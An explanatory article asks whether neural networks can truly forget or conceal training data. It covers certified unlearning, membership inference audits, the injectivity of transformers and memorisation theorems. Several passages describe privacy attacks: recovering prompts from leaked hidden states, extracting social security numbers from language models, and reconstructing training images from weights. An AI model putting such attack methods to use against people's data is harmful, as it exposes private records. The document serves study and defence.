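# Is it mathematically impossible for a neural network to forget or conceal what it has learned?

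## What it would mean for a network to forget or to conceal

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a medical record, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. What it computes depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Machine unlearning studies how to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained network. To claim that neural networks cannot keep secrets is to claim that unlearning is hopeless, because whatever a network has learned stays in its weights and anyone who looks hard enough will find it.

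Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take that right to cover models trained on the data, though *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes this reading as still under debate. Copyright owners want protected works removed from models, and people who worry about misuse want dangerous facts removed, such as the memorised bioweapons information that motivates *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*.

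### One request for deletion

Suppose a clinic trains a network on 10,000 patient records to predict which patients will be back in hospital within a month. One patient, Ana, then asks the clinic to remove her record.

The clinic trained its network by gradient descent. It started from random weights and measured how wrong the predictions were (the loss). It then worked out the gradient, the direction in which a change of the weights raises the loss fastest, and moved the weights a small step the opposite way. It repeated this many thousands of times:

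new weights = old weights − η × (average, over all records, of the gradient of the loss on each record)

Here η is the size of the step. Ana's record supplies one of the 10,000 terms in the average. Adding up her terms and subtracting them would not remove all of her influence, because from the second step onwards the clinic computed everyone else's gradients at weights that her record had already shifted. The other patients' terms therefore also depend on her record, so the clinic can't locate her influence in the weights as it could locate a row in a database.

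Ana's record is the *forget set*, which in other cases may hold thousands of records. The other 9,999 records are the *retained data*. *Retraining* means training a new network from scratch on the retained data alone. It is the usual standard for correct deletion, because a record that was not used in training cannot have influenced the result. The starting weights and the order of the records are random, so retraining twice gives two different networks, and the standard is strictly a probability distribution over networks.

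### Four senses of forgetting

Ana's request might be about *influence*, in which case the clinic would need a network that retraining without her data could just as well have produced. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the word "unlearning" only in this sense. The weights must reveal nothing about Ana beyond what the retained data already imply, but some inferences about her will still be possible. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, point out that one can always infer something about a forget set without having it. For example, if the training images are faces, the deleted ones probably had two eyes as well.

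Much work on language models aims only to keep the material out of the model's *outputs*. Developers train the model to refuse certain questions, lower the probability of certain answers, or put a filter between the model and the user. The filter changes none of the model's weights. Bogen and colleagues call this goal suppression and treat removal as a separate goal that needs different methods.

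Forgetting can also mean that nobody can *recover* the material with a stated amount of effort. The amount must be stated because anyone with a copy of Ana's record and enough time can teach it to the network again. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) allows 50 documents from the forget set and at most 500 training steps, then measures how much accuracy on the forgotten material comes back. More documents or steps would restore more of it. In *SoK*, a survey of 187 works, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) also want to judge forgetting by how easily a model relearns, and they call forgetting shallow when a little guidance is enough to bring the material back.

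Finally, Ana may want the *knowledge itself* gone, and even retraining the network without her record may not achieve that. If she has an inherited condition and her two sisters are patients at the same clinic, the retrained network might still predict her condition correctly from their records. Bogen and colleagues make the same point with Spiderman. A developer can remove every copyrighted picture of him from the training data and still end up with a model that draws something very like him.

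The difference between influence and knowledge matters most for skills. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematics problems, whose developer later has to delete the solutions. The model stops answering those questions but remains good at hard mathematics. If forgetting means removing the solutions' influence, the model may keep this skill only if a model retrained without them would also have it. Someone worried about weapons would apply a different standard, because a dangerous skill is a problem whichever documents it came from.

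### Two observers to conceal from

A network conceals information if it keeps the information but stops an observer from getting at it, so whether something is concealed depends on the observer. One kind of observer sees only the outputs, like a member of the public using a chatbot. Another has the weights and can do anything with them, including running the network on chosen inputs, reading its internal states (the numbers it computes between input and output), or training it further.

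Golatkar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its owner removes the output for the digit 9, so the network now labels every picture of a 9 as some digit from 0 to 8. The first observer, who sees only the outputs, finds no trace of a 9. The second, who can inspect the layers underneath, may still find one. For language models, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) treats the information about a sensitive fact that is visible in the output and the information in the internal states as separate quantities. Changes to the final stage of the model can push the first close to zero, but they do not affect the second, which depends on the earlier layers.

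It is harder to say whether a network can hide something from a person who has the weights, because the weights may contain information that would take an infeasible amount of computation to extract.

### Exact, certified and heuristic unlearning

Unlearning methods fall into three classes according to what their designers can prove. *Exact unlearning* produces the same network that retraining would or, if training involves chance, a network drawn from the same probability distribution. *Certified unlearning* comes with a proof that its result is statistically close to that of a process that never used the forget set. *Heuristic unlearning* adjusts the trained network quickly, for instance by running gradient descent backwards on the forget set, but comes with no proof.

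"Statistically close" has a precise meaning, which Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, adapted from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. Let U be the clinic's network after the deletion procedure, and R a network from a process that never used Ana's record. The deletion is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set S of possible networks,

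Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

Guo and colleagues take R to be the retrained network. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) requires only that some suitable R exist, a weaker condition that matters below. The set S can represent any property of the weights. The first line rules out leftover traces, meaning properties much more common after the deletion than in networks built without Ana. The second rules out the opposite sign of deletion, the loss of something that a network built without her would normally have. Retraining satisfies both lines with ε = 0 and δ = 0.

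The δ is a small allowance for rare events. People often read it as the probability that the rest of the guarantee fails. That is roughly right, but Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) warn in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* that the two are not equivalent.

Most of the guarantee depends on ε, which is easiest to understand as a limit on how much an observer's suspicion can change. If δ is zero, inspecting the network can multiply or divide the odds that the clinic once used Ana's record by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, and Kazan and colleagues calculate that a suspicion of 50% can move only to between 48% and 52%. With ε = 5 the factor is about 148. In *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, Damien Desfontaines calculates that a suspicion of 10% can then climb to 94%, because odds of 1 to 9 become odds of 148 to 9. (The first example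 is about a manager guessing an employee's survey answer and the second is about a person's presence in a database, but the same arithmetic applies to Ana's record.) These are worst cases, and a real observer may learn far less, but a certificate with ε = 5 does not rule them out.

Requiring the new weights to be numerically close to retrained ones is not enough, as a counterexample from Guo and colleagues shows. Suppose one particular weight in a simple model moves away from zero only if Ana's record is in the training data. Retraining without her record leaves that weight at exactly zero, while a careless deletion shrinks it to 0.0001. The two models are almost identical, but the nonzero weight still proves that the clinic used her record. The inequality rules out this kind of deletion. Let S be the set of models in which that weight is not zero. The probability of S is 1 after the deletion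 and 0 after retraining, so the first line becomes 1 ≤ 0 + δ, and no value of ε can make it hold. Certified methods usually add random noise to mask what the deletion leaves behind.

### Testing for a trace

A *membership inference* test is a way to guess from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training data. It works because models tend to be more confident on data they were trained on. If a certificate of deletion with a small ε is valid, no such test can do much better than chance on the deleted records, so a test that does refutes the certificate.

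Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, turned this into an audit. They randomly chose batches of data to train on and then delete, and after the deletion they tried to guess from the resulting model which batches they had chosen. The more often the guesses were right, the larger ε had to be. For the certified methods, the audit could show only that ε was above very small values. For the heuristic ones, it often showed that ε was above 50 or 60. Since e^50 is about 5 × 10^21, a guarantee at that level would be practically meaningless. The audit can only disprove a guarantee, because a method that passes might still fail against a better way of guessing.

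Exact unlearning makes the new network what it would have been without Ana's data, but someone who kept a copy of the old network may still work out that she asked to be removed. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) deleted records exactly from simple models and then ran a membership test. Given only the new model, the test did no better than chance. Given the old model as well, it picked out the deleted records with a score of 0.89 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

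### Counting information

Unlike membership inference, *mutual information* does not depend on the skill of whoever runs the test. It is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another to an observer with unlimited computing power. Suppose an observer who has not seen the weights thinks it equally likely that the clinic did or did not use Ana's record, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the weights always settle the question, the mutual information is one bit. If they raise the observer's confidence in the right answer to 90%, it is about half a bit, and if the weights are equally probable with or without the record, it is zero. The measure applies only to quantities that could have turned out differently, so one has to treat the record's presence as a matter of chance. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) measures memorisation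 by the mutual information between a model and its whole training set.

A short theorem governs how this quantity can change. The *data-processing inequality* states that processing which does not consult the data cannot add information about it. If g is any computation on the weights that makes no fresh use of the training data, then

I(data; g(weights)) ≤ I(data; weights)

where I stands for mutual information. The network's answers to an outsider's questions are a computation of this kind, and so are its internal states on those questions and whatever a small classifier can read from them. If the weights hold nothing about Ana, none of these can. The reverse does not follow, and outputs that reveal nothing are compatible with weights that reveal everything. Certificates behave in the same way: Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, note that an (ε, δ) guarantee on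 a model survives any further processing of it.

The proviso about not consulting the data matters in practice because a relearning test, such as the one with 50 documents, feeds part of the forget set back into the model. Some of what returns may therefore come from the documents and not from the weights. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a way to avoid this problem, which is to retrain the model on some of the supposedly removed facts and test whether it gets better at other facts that are independent of them.

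### Why the bare claim is false

A network can forget completely. If the clinic sets every weight in its network to zero, the result is the same whatever records it trained on, so the weights carry no information about Ana or anyone else. By the data-processing inequality, no output, internal state or test can extract any either. At most, the zeros reveal that someone made a request.

Golatkar and colleagues make the same argument for any constant weights. A procedure that always returns zeros even satisfies the looser definition perfectly, with ε and δ both zero, because it never uses Ana's record. Radić and colleagues find the same loophole in their own definition and close it by separately requiring that the procedure leave a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to delete.

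The unqualified claim that a network cannot conceal what it has learned is also false when the observer sees only outputs. If the clinic zeroes only the last layer, the network gives every patient the same prediction, but the earlier layers keep everything they had learned.

Of course no clinic wants either network. Between full memory and a blank lies a sliding scale, which Golatkar and colleagues demonstrate by adding random noise to the weights: the more noise, the less remains of the deleted data and the worse the network performs. They express the real aim as making one sum as small as possible,

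loss on the retained data + λ × remaining trace of the forget set

where λ sets how much weight forgetting gets against usefulness. Zeroing the weights is cheap, and anyone who holds them can check it at a glance, but it throws out the other 9,999 patients along with Ana. Retraining removes only Ana and keeps the network useful, at the price of a full training run, and an outsider who receives the new weights still needs some way to confirm which records went into them. What remains to be settled is whether a network can forget selectively and cheaply, without losing its usefulness, and in a way that others can check.

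## The argument that a language model loses no information about its input

A network with every weight at zero has forgotten everything, but it is also useless. Someone who believes that networks can't forget or conceal what they have learned may reply that ordinary training never produces such a network. The strongest formal support for this reply comes from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025), which proves that a language model trained in the usual way almost surely gives every prompt a different internal state. The state therefore identifies the prompt, and in that sense the model loses no information about its input.

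### The theorem and its conditions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and takes prompts of up to 1,024 tokens. Each of its layers computes a state, which is a list of 768 numbers, for every position in the prompt. The model predicts the next token using only the last layer's state at the last position. This *last state* is written r(s; θ), where s is the prompt and θ is the model's weights.

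One would expect the last state to lose something. A thousand tokens go into a single list of numbers, and several of the operations on the way send different inputs to the same result. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the average from a list of numbers, so two lists that differ only in their average come out the same. Nikolaou and colleagues nevertheless prove that, with probability one,

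s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

for all prompts s and s′ that fit into the model, where θ_T stands for the weights after T steps of training. A function that sends different inputs to different results in this way is *injective*. The theorem has four main conditions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current language models, in which the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. Its vocabulary and its maximum prompt length are finite.
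- Every operation in it is *real-analytic*, which means that near any point a convergent power series gives its values. Polynomials and exponentials qualify, and functions with a sharp corner do not. All 18 language models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed meet this condition in the part where it might fail, their activation functions.
- The starting weights are random and come from a distribution with a density, such as the normal distribution, so that no single value has a positive probability.
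- Training consists of finitely many gradient steps, each with a step size between 0 and 1. The choice of training data for each step doesn't matter.

The probability is over the random starting weights, so the theorem does not rule out deliberate erasure. If someone gives two tokens the same *embedding* (the list of numbers that stands for a token when it enters the model), swapping one for the other does not change anything the model computes afterwards. A model with all its weights at zero also loses information, because it has the same last state for every prompt.

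### Why two prompts almost never collide

Take two different prompts, s and s′, and consider the squared distance between their last states as a function of the weights:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide exactly where h is zero. Since the model is a finite chain of real-analytic operations, h is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of *measure zero*, meaning a set with no volume. For example, x² + y² − 1 is zero only on a circle, which has no area, so a random point in the plane has probability zero of landing on it.

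The proof still has to show that h is not zero everywhere, and a single choice of weights that gives the two prompts different last states is enough. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, one can switch off all the layers, so that the last state is just the embedding of the last token plus a list of numbers for its position, and choose these values so that the sums differ. If the prompts differ only at earlier positions, one can set a single attention head (a component that carries information between positions) so that the last position draws almost entirely on the first place where they differ. For each pair of prompts, the weights where h is zero therefore form a set with no volume. There are finitely many prompts, so there are finitely many such sets, and their union also has no volume. Random starting weights therefore fall outside all of them with probability one.

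Training could still move the weights onto the collision set. For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, the loss is (θ − 1)²/2, and the step size is 1. The gradient is θ − 1, so one step of gradient descent changes the weight to θ − (θ − 1) = 1, whatever its initial value. The whole distribution of weights is then concentrated on a single point, which has measure zero.

To exclude such a collapse, Nikolaou and colleagues look at how a gradient step changes small volumes of weight space. The factor is the determinant of I − ηH, where η is the step size and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A step can flatten a region only where this determinant is zero. The determinant is again a real-analytic function of the weights, so one point where it is not zero is enough. At the all-zero weights it equals

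(1 − η²‖w‖²)^d

where d is the length of a state and w is the difference between a uniform guess over the vocabulary and the correct answer. The length of w is always below 1, so the expression is positive for any step size between 0 and 1. Outside a set of measure zero, then, a gradient step is locally invertible. It can stretch and bend a region but cannot flatten it. The distribution of the weights still has a density after one step, and after any finite number of steps, so the trained weights also miss the collision set with probability one.

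*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025), a follow-up, extends the result to the states of every layer and to other optimisers, such as Adam, as long as their updates do not flatten regions either. The extension does not cover some common practices, such as capping large gradients and computing updates at low precision.

### The search for collisions

The theorem gives no minimum distance between states, and two states that differ only in the thirtieth decimal place would be the same for practical purposes. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore measured the distances in six models. They compared the last states for every pair of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, general web text and Python code, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last, both far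 above the 0.000001 threshold for a collision.

They then looked where a collision seemed most likely. They took the ten prompts with the closest states, extended each with every token in the vocabulary in turn, and compared more than 343 billion pairs of results per model. Again, none collided. The nearest neighbours were mostly snippets of Python code that differed only in a few line breaks at the end.

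This is good evidence about ordinary text, but it can't be much more than that, because there are too many possible prompts to search them all. Even in one of the smaller models, Google's Gemma 3-1B, single-token prompts alone form over 34 billion pairs.

### Recovering the prompt

If every prompt has its own state, one could in principle find the prompt by trying them all, but a 20-token prompt to GPT-2 Small could take up to 50,257^20 attempts. Nikolaou and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which recovers the prompt one token at a time. The model processes tokens from left to right, so the state at the first position depends only on the first token. SIPIT runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state, keeps that token, and repeats the search at the second position, where only the second token is unknown. A prompt of T tokens takes at most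 T × 50,257 attempts, or about a million for 20 tokens. Using gradients to choose which candidates to try first reduces the number much further.

On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. The same search took over an hour when it tried candidates in random order. However, an attacker needs both the model's weights, at least up to the layer in question, and the states at every position of that layer. The attacker could get these states if a server's cache leaks, or if a phone computes the first layers of a model and sends the states to a server for the rest.

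In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (July 2026) tried a different search on GPT-2 Small with the same kind of access. Their method adjusts a continuous stand-in for the unknown token until the states match, then picks a real token close to it, whereas SIPIT repeatedly moves to real tokens during the search. Their method recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. The figure rose to 97.5% when they doubled the number of steps and tested up to 10,000 candidates per position instead of 2,000. In their comparison of the two methods, SIPIT recovered every prompt and was at least 27 times faster.

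The failures in the first run thus occurred mostly because the search missed the right token. They involved the most common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close together and are easy to confuse. The search recovered names, technical terms and digits almost every time, so the parts of a prompt that someone would most want to keep private were the easiest to recover. Słowikowski and Majewski also found that an attacker can check a recovery without seeing the original prompt, because a wrong token causes a mismatch in the states many orders of magnitude larger than rounding error.

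Both attacks use the states at every position, whereas the theorem is about the last state alone. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering a prompt from the last state to future work, and it may be hard to find. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) froze several language models and trained a second network to reconstruct the input from the last state. For a Llama model with about a billion weights, the second network reconstructed 34.8% of the tokens correctly for 16-token inputs and 5.3% for 512-token inputs. For a small transformer with random, untrained weights, it reconstructed 4.7% on the longer inputs, so training had added very little that the second network could use. Badger set a budget of about 24 hours on one modern processor, and a larger effort might recover more. But the theorem also covers the untrained transformer, so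 its last state almost surely identifies the prompt even though the second network could recover hardly any of it.

### The prompt is not the training data

Up to this point the thing preserved has been the prompt that the model is reading at the moment. The clinic's problem with Ana is about a record that the network saw during training, and that can survive only in the weights. Badger draws the same line between the two places, with some simplification: what a model got from training is in its weights, and what it got from the current input is in its internal states. In terms of mutual information, the theorem implies that

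I(prompt; last state, given the weights) = all the information in the prompt

while the question about Ana concerns I(training data; weights), a different quantity.

A language model can preserve all the information in its input and still forget what it learned in training. The theorem holds for the random starting weights, before any training, so a model can be injective without having learned anything. It also holds after retraining. If a company trained one language model on Ana's record and another from scratch without it, both would be injective with probability one, so that property could not be used to tell them apart. A model can therefore be injective even if it has completely forgotten a record.

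An experiment by Nikolaou and colleagues supports this. They ran SIPIT on GPT-2 with 50 passages from WebText, which OpenAI used to train the model; 50 from Wikipedia, which was not in the training data; and 50 random strings of tokens. If the recovery depended on the model's memory of its training data, the WebText passages should have been easiest. SIPIT recovered all three groups without error, and the WebText passages took the longest, averaging 146 seconds against 107 for the random strings.

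Nikolaou and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They discuss the Hamburg data protection commissioner's 2024 argument that the weights of a language model are not personal data. They reply that this argument concerns training data in weights and leaves open the status of internal states, which they think the law should treat like the user's text. This is a reason to protect stored states, but it does not affect whether a company can remove a record from a model.

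### What finite precision changes

The theorem also assumes that weights and states are real numbers with unlimited precision. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it can represent only finitely many settings of the weights, and any finite set has measure zero. The theorem allows exceptions on an unknown set of measure zero, so all of these settings could be exceptions. Strictly speaking, then, it doesn't guarantee that any stored network is injective. The evidence that stored networks are injective on ordinary prompts comes from the collision tests.

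For long prompts one can show by counting that some collisions must exist. A full-length prompt to GPT-2 Small is a choice of 1,024 tokens from 50,257, so naming one takes

1,024 × log₂(50,257) ≈ 15,992 bits

The last state consists of 768 numbers. At 16 bits each, a common format for running language models, it holds 768 × 16 = 12,288 bits. There are then more prompts than possible states, on average at least 2^3,704 prompts for each state, so some prompts must share a state whatever the model's weights are. Prompts begin to outnumber states at a length of 787 tokens. At 32 bits per number, the last state holds 24,576 bits, and there are enough possible states for each prompt to have its own, though some prompts may still share one.

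Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, which is one reason tests on real text don't find the collisions. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, identified a more natural case in which the states become nearly identical. They compared a text that ends in a long run of one token with the same text plus one more repetition of that token. They proved that, if the influence of position fades with distance, the last states of the two texts come arbitrarily close as the run grows. With exact real numbers the states may never coincide, so this doesn't contradict the injectivity theorem. In a 16-bit format the difference eventually becomes too small to store, and the model must then treat the two texts alike.

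Barbero and colleagues saw a related weakness in Google's Gemini 1.5. They gave it a string of ones with a single zero at the end and asked for the last digit. At a length of about 300 it began to answer "one". (The closest pairs in the collision tests, code with and without extra line breaks at the end, look like a mild case of the same thing.)

How coarse the rounding can be before states merge depends on the distance between them. von Strauss gives a simple bound. Rounding each of the d numbers in a state to the nearest multiple of δ moves the state by at most √d × δ/2. Two states at a distance m cannot meet if each moves by less than m/2, so no collision can occur as long as

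δ < m / √d

For Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096 and the smallest distance in the last layer was 0.620, so any rounding step below about 0.0097 would have kept all the tested prompts distinct.

Von Strauss tested Llama and Qwen models on prompts from 100,000 texts. He found no collisions at full precision or with states rounded to 8 bits, and a small number with states rounded to 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none at 4 bits, but they had rounded the weights rather than the states. A model with rounded weights still computes its states at a higher precision, so nearby states don't necessarily merge.

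Finite precision does little to protect a prompt from someone who has the states at every position. For a full-length prompt to GPT-2 Small, those states take up more than 12 million bits at 16 bits per number, while the prompt itself can be encoded in 15,992 bits.

### Whether training can run backwards

The second half of the proof suggests another argument, this time about the weights. If a gradient step is invertible, it never turns two different sets of weights into the same set. Any difference Ana's record made to the weights would then survive all later training on the retained data, and someone could find it by running the steps in reverse.

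The simplest case seems to bear this out. Suppose the clinic's model has a single weight θ, and that the loss on the retained data is (θ − 1)²/2. Without Ana's record the weight would now be 0, and with it the weight is 0.001. The clinic carries on training on the retained data alone, with a step size of 0.5:

new θ = θ − 0.5 × (θ − 1) = (θ + 1)/2

Each step halves the weight's distance to 1. After t steps the weight is 1 − 2^−t if it started at 0 and 1 − 0.999 × 2^−t if it started at 0.001. The gap between them, 0.001 × 2^−t, keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Each step also has an exact inverse, old θ = 2 × new θ − 1, and repeating it would recover the starting weight.

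On a computer, the two runs do reach the same weight. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are 2^−53 apart, and by step 44 the gap between the runs is smaller than that. The run from 0 reaches 1 − 2^−53 after 53 steps. The next step should give 1 − 2^−54, but that lies halfway between 1 − 2^−53 and 1, and the standard rounding rule rounds it to 1. Within 60 steps the computer stores both weights as exactly 1. The gradient there is zero, so further training doesn't change them, and the inverse step gives 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 every time. No one can tell from the final weight whether the clinic used Ana's record.

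This example favors forgetting because its loss has one lowest point and every run ends there. In a large network, a small early difference may instead grow, so that the two runs finish far apart. Rounding can erase a trace, but there is no general guarantee that it will or that it won't. Von Strauss notes that in finite precision every update is singular in the strict mathematical sense, so the proof that training preserves injectivity no longer applies.

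Even with real numbers, the proof doesn't show that training can be run backwards. It shows that a gradient step is *locally* invertible, which still allows two distant starting points to give the same result. For example, with the loss θ⁴/4 and a step size of 0.5, the new weight is θ − 0.5θ³. The step is locally invertible at both 0 and √2, but it takes both to 0, so someone who has only the new weight can't tell which of the two it came from.

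Reversing a step also requires the data. To undo it, one has to solve

old θ − η × (gradient of the loss at old θ) = new θ

for the old weights, and the loss in this equation is the loss on the records used in that step. An investigator who is trying to find out whether Ana's record was among them does not have this equation to solve.

Most importantly, the theorem holds the training data fixed and varies the starting weights. It does not show that different data must lead to different weights, and in some simple cases they do not. Suppose a model with one weight, θ, learns the average of its records, and its loss on a record x is (θ − x)²/2. The gradient, averaged over the records, is θ minus their average. If two clinics start from the same weight, one that trains on the records 0 and 2 therefore takes exactly the same steps as one that trains on 1 and 1, and both end at the same weight.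 No amount of precision or computing power could recover from that weight which pair of records was used.

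## The argument from memorisation, and the limit set by storage

A model that only has to learn an average can lose the records behind it, but most tasks require learning more than an average. The second argument that networks can't forget is that they may have to keep information about individual records to predict well. Two theorems prove this for certain kinds of data, and experimenters have extracted images and whole books from trained networks. However, a large language model has far too few bits to store more than a small fraction of its training text.

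### Why a network must memorise rare cases

Suppose the clinic's patients fall into thousands of groups, each with its own illness and risk of return. A few groups are large, but most are so small that only one member, or none, appears among the 10,000 records, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. Ana is the only patient in the records with her condition. If the other 9,999 records give no hint of how such patients fare, the network can predict the outcome for the next one only by memorising what happened to Ana.

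Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measures this kind of memorisation by comparing training with the record and training without it:

memorisation = Pr[right answer on the record after training with it] − Pr[right answer on the record after training without it]

A value near 1 means that the network gets the record right only because it trained on it.

To do well on moderately rare conditions, the network has to memorise extremely rare ones too. If one patient in 10,000 has Ana's condition, memorising her outcome helps with about one future patient in 10,000, but if only one person in a billion has it, memorising it helps almost nobody. The clinic has a single record in either case, so it can't tell how rare the condition is.

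Feldman's theorem puts a price on not doing so. In the simplest version of his model, every learning method satisfies

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of one-record groups that it gets wrong)

where τ is the expected share of the population in a group, given that the group supplied exactly one record. Feldman works this out for 50,000 records from 50,000 groups, with the size of the i-th largest group proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the records are then the only one from their group, and each of these that the learner gets wrong adds about 0.47/50,000 to its error. With ten possible answers, a learner that doesn't fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, in a problem where even the best learner is wrong about 15% of the time.

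Training with differential privacy, which at small ε keeps a network from memorising any single answer, does lower accuracy. In an experiment Feldman cites, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. In later work, he and Chiyuan Zhang identified memorised examples in standard image collections and found that networks trained without them were significantly less accurate.

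The network only has to memorise the answer here. For Ana, that is one bit recording whether she came back within a month, and the network could lose the rest of her record.

### Why useless details may have to stay

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proves that a learner may have to keep much more than the answer. One of the paper's tasks is a simplified version of text prediction. There are n sources, each with its own string of d random bits. Each training example names a source and gives the beginning of its string, up to a random point, and the next bit. In the test, the learner gets another beginning from one of the sources and has to predict the next bit.

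Suppose a source appears only once in training, with the first 600 bits of its string. The test might stop after 14 bits or after 500, and the learner would then need bit 15 or bit 501. The bits are random, so none gives a clue to any other, and the learner has to keep all 600 although the test will use at most one. For a source with one example, a learner whose error is within ε of the best possible must keep, on average, at least

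(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε)) bits

where (d + 1)/2 is the average length of an example and h(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability p. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 430 of the 500 bits in an average example.

In the full version of the task, some bits in each example are wrong. The learner can't distinguish them from the correct bits, so it stores both.

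The other task is closer to the clinic's. Each group of patients shares fixed values for a few of d yes-or-no features, and the rest are random. The learner must name a new patient's group. In the experiments of Brown and colleagues, d was 1,000 and about 170 features were fixed. Nobody can tell from a single member of a group which features are fixed, so the learner must also keep information about the 830 or so random ones.

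For both tasks, any learner close enough to the best possible accuracy satisfies

I(training data; model | true distribution) ≥ c × n × d

where n is the number of training examples and c is a positive constant. The training data contain only about n × d bits in all, so a fixed fraction of them ends up in the model. The condition after the bar makes this a strong result. It leaves out whatever an observer could predict from knowing the true strings and the fixed features. What remains is peculiar to the sample, such as errors and coin tosses, and is useless for the task.

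The bound depends on groups that appear only once. With n examples from n equally common groups, about 37% of the examples are the only one from their group. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, show that a learner can memorise less when it has more examples of the group it must recognise. In the task with fixed features, each further example from the group divides the required amount by about four. When the groups are bell-shaped clusters of points, the amount falls only in inverse proportion to the number of examples, and collecting more data is the only way to reduce it without losing accuracy.

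Real data may also require less memorisation than these tasks. Brown and colleagues assume that the groups are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about another, and they call this a significant simplification for language or images. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

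Even where the theorems apply, they concern the network produced by training on a given set of records, and they don't rule out removing a record later. Feldman's definition itself involves a second network, which is trained without the record and has not memorised it. The clinic can get such a network by retraining without Ana's record, but the prediction for the next patient with her condition will be worse.

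### Records recovered from trained networks

A bound on mutual information does not guarantee that anyone can extract the information in a reasonable time. Brown and colleagues therefore attacked small classifiers they trained on 500 artificial records. The attacker saw only the outputs and searched for the input that the classifier would most confidently assign to a given one-member group. The better of two such attacks recovered nearly every bit from a simple linear classifier and 97.7% of the bits from a neural network. In one run, the attack recovered almost 90% of the bits while the network still misclassified nearly every new member of these groups.

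Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration of memorisation on real text in *The Secret Sharer*. They took 5 megabytes of financial news, added one sentence containing a social security number, and trained a network with about 600,000 weights to predict the next character. Given the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the network completed the number. In another test they inserted a random nine-digit number once, and the trained network gave it a higher probability than any other of the billion possible numbers. They stopped training before the network began to overfit, so training for too long was not the cause. From networks trained on the emails of Enron employees, they recovered three of the ten social security and credit card numbers they looked for. Of the defences they tried, only differential privacy eliminated the problem, and it made the networks somewhat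 less accurate.

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, worked from the weights alone. They used networks that sort images into two classes, such as animals and vehicles. For certain networks of this type, theory predicts that long training brings the weights close to a solution of

weights = sum over the training images of λ × label × (gradient of the network's output on that image)

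where the label is +1 or −1 and the coefficient λ is zero except for the images nearest the boundary between the classes. An attacker who has the weights can start from random images and coefficients and adjust them until the two sides match. With 500 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, there are about 1.5 million unknown pixel values. The network has about 4.1 million weights, each of which supplies one equation. Haim and colleagues recovered dozens of recognisable training images in this way.

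Their conditions were favourable, since the networks made a million passes over only 500 images. The attack became harder as the number of images grew. Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks*, extended the attack to more than two classes and reported preliminary success with 5,000 images. But *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) shows that the equation alone is not always enough to recover the data. When the search started far from the true images, its results were much further from them. An attacker therefore needs some prior knowledge of the data. Haim and colleagues had a little, because they knew the range of pixel values.

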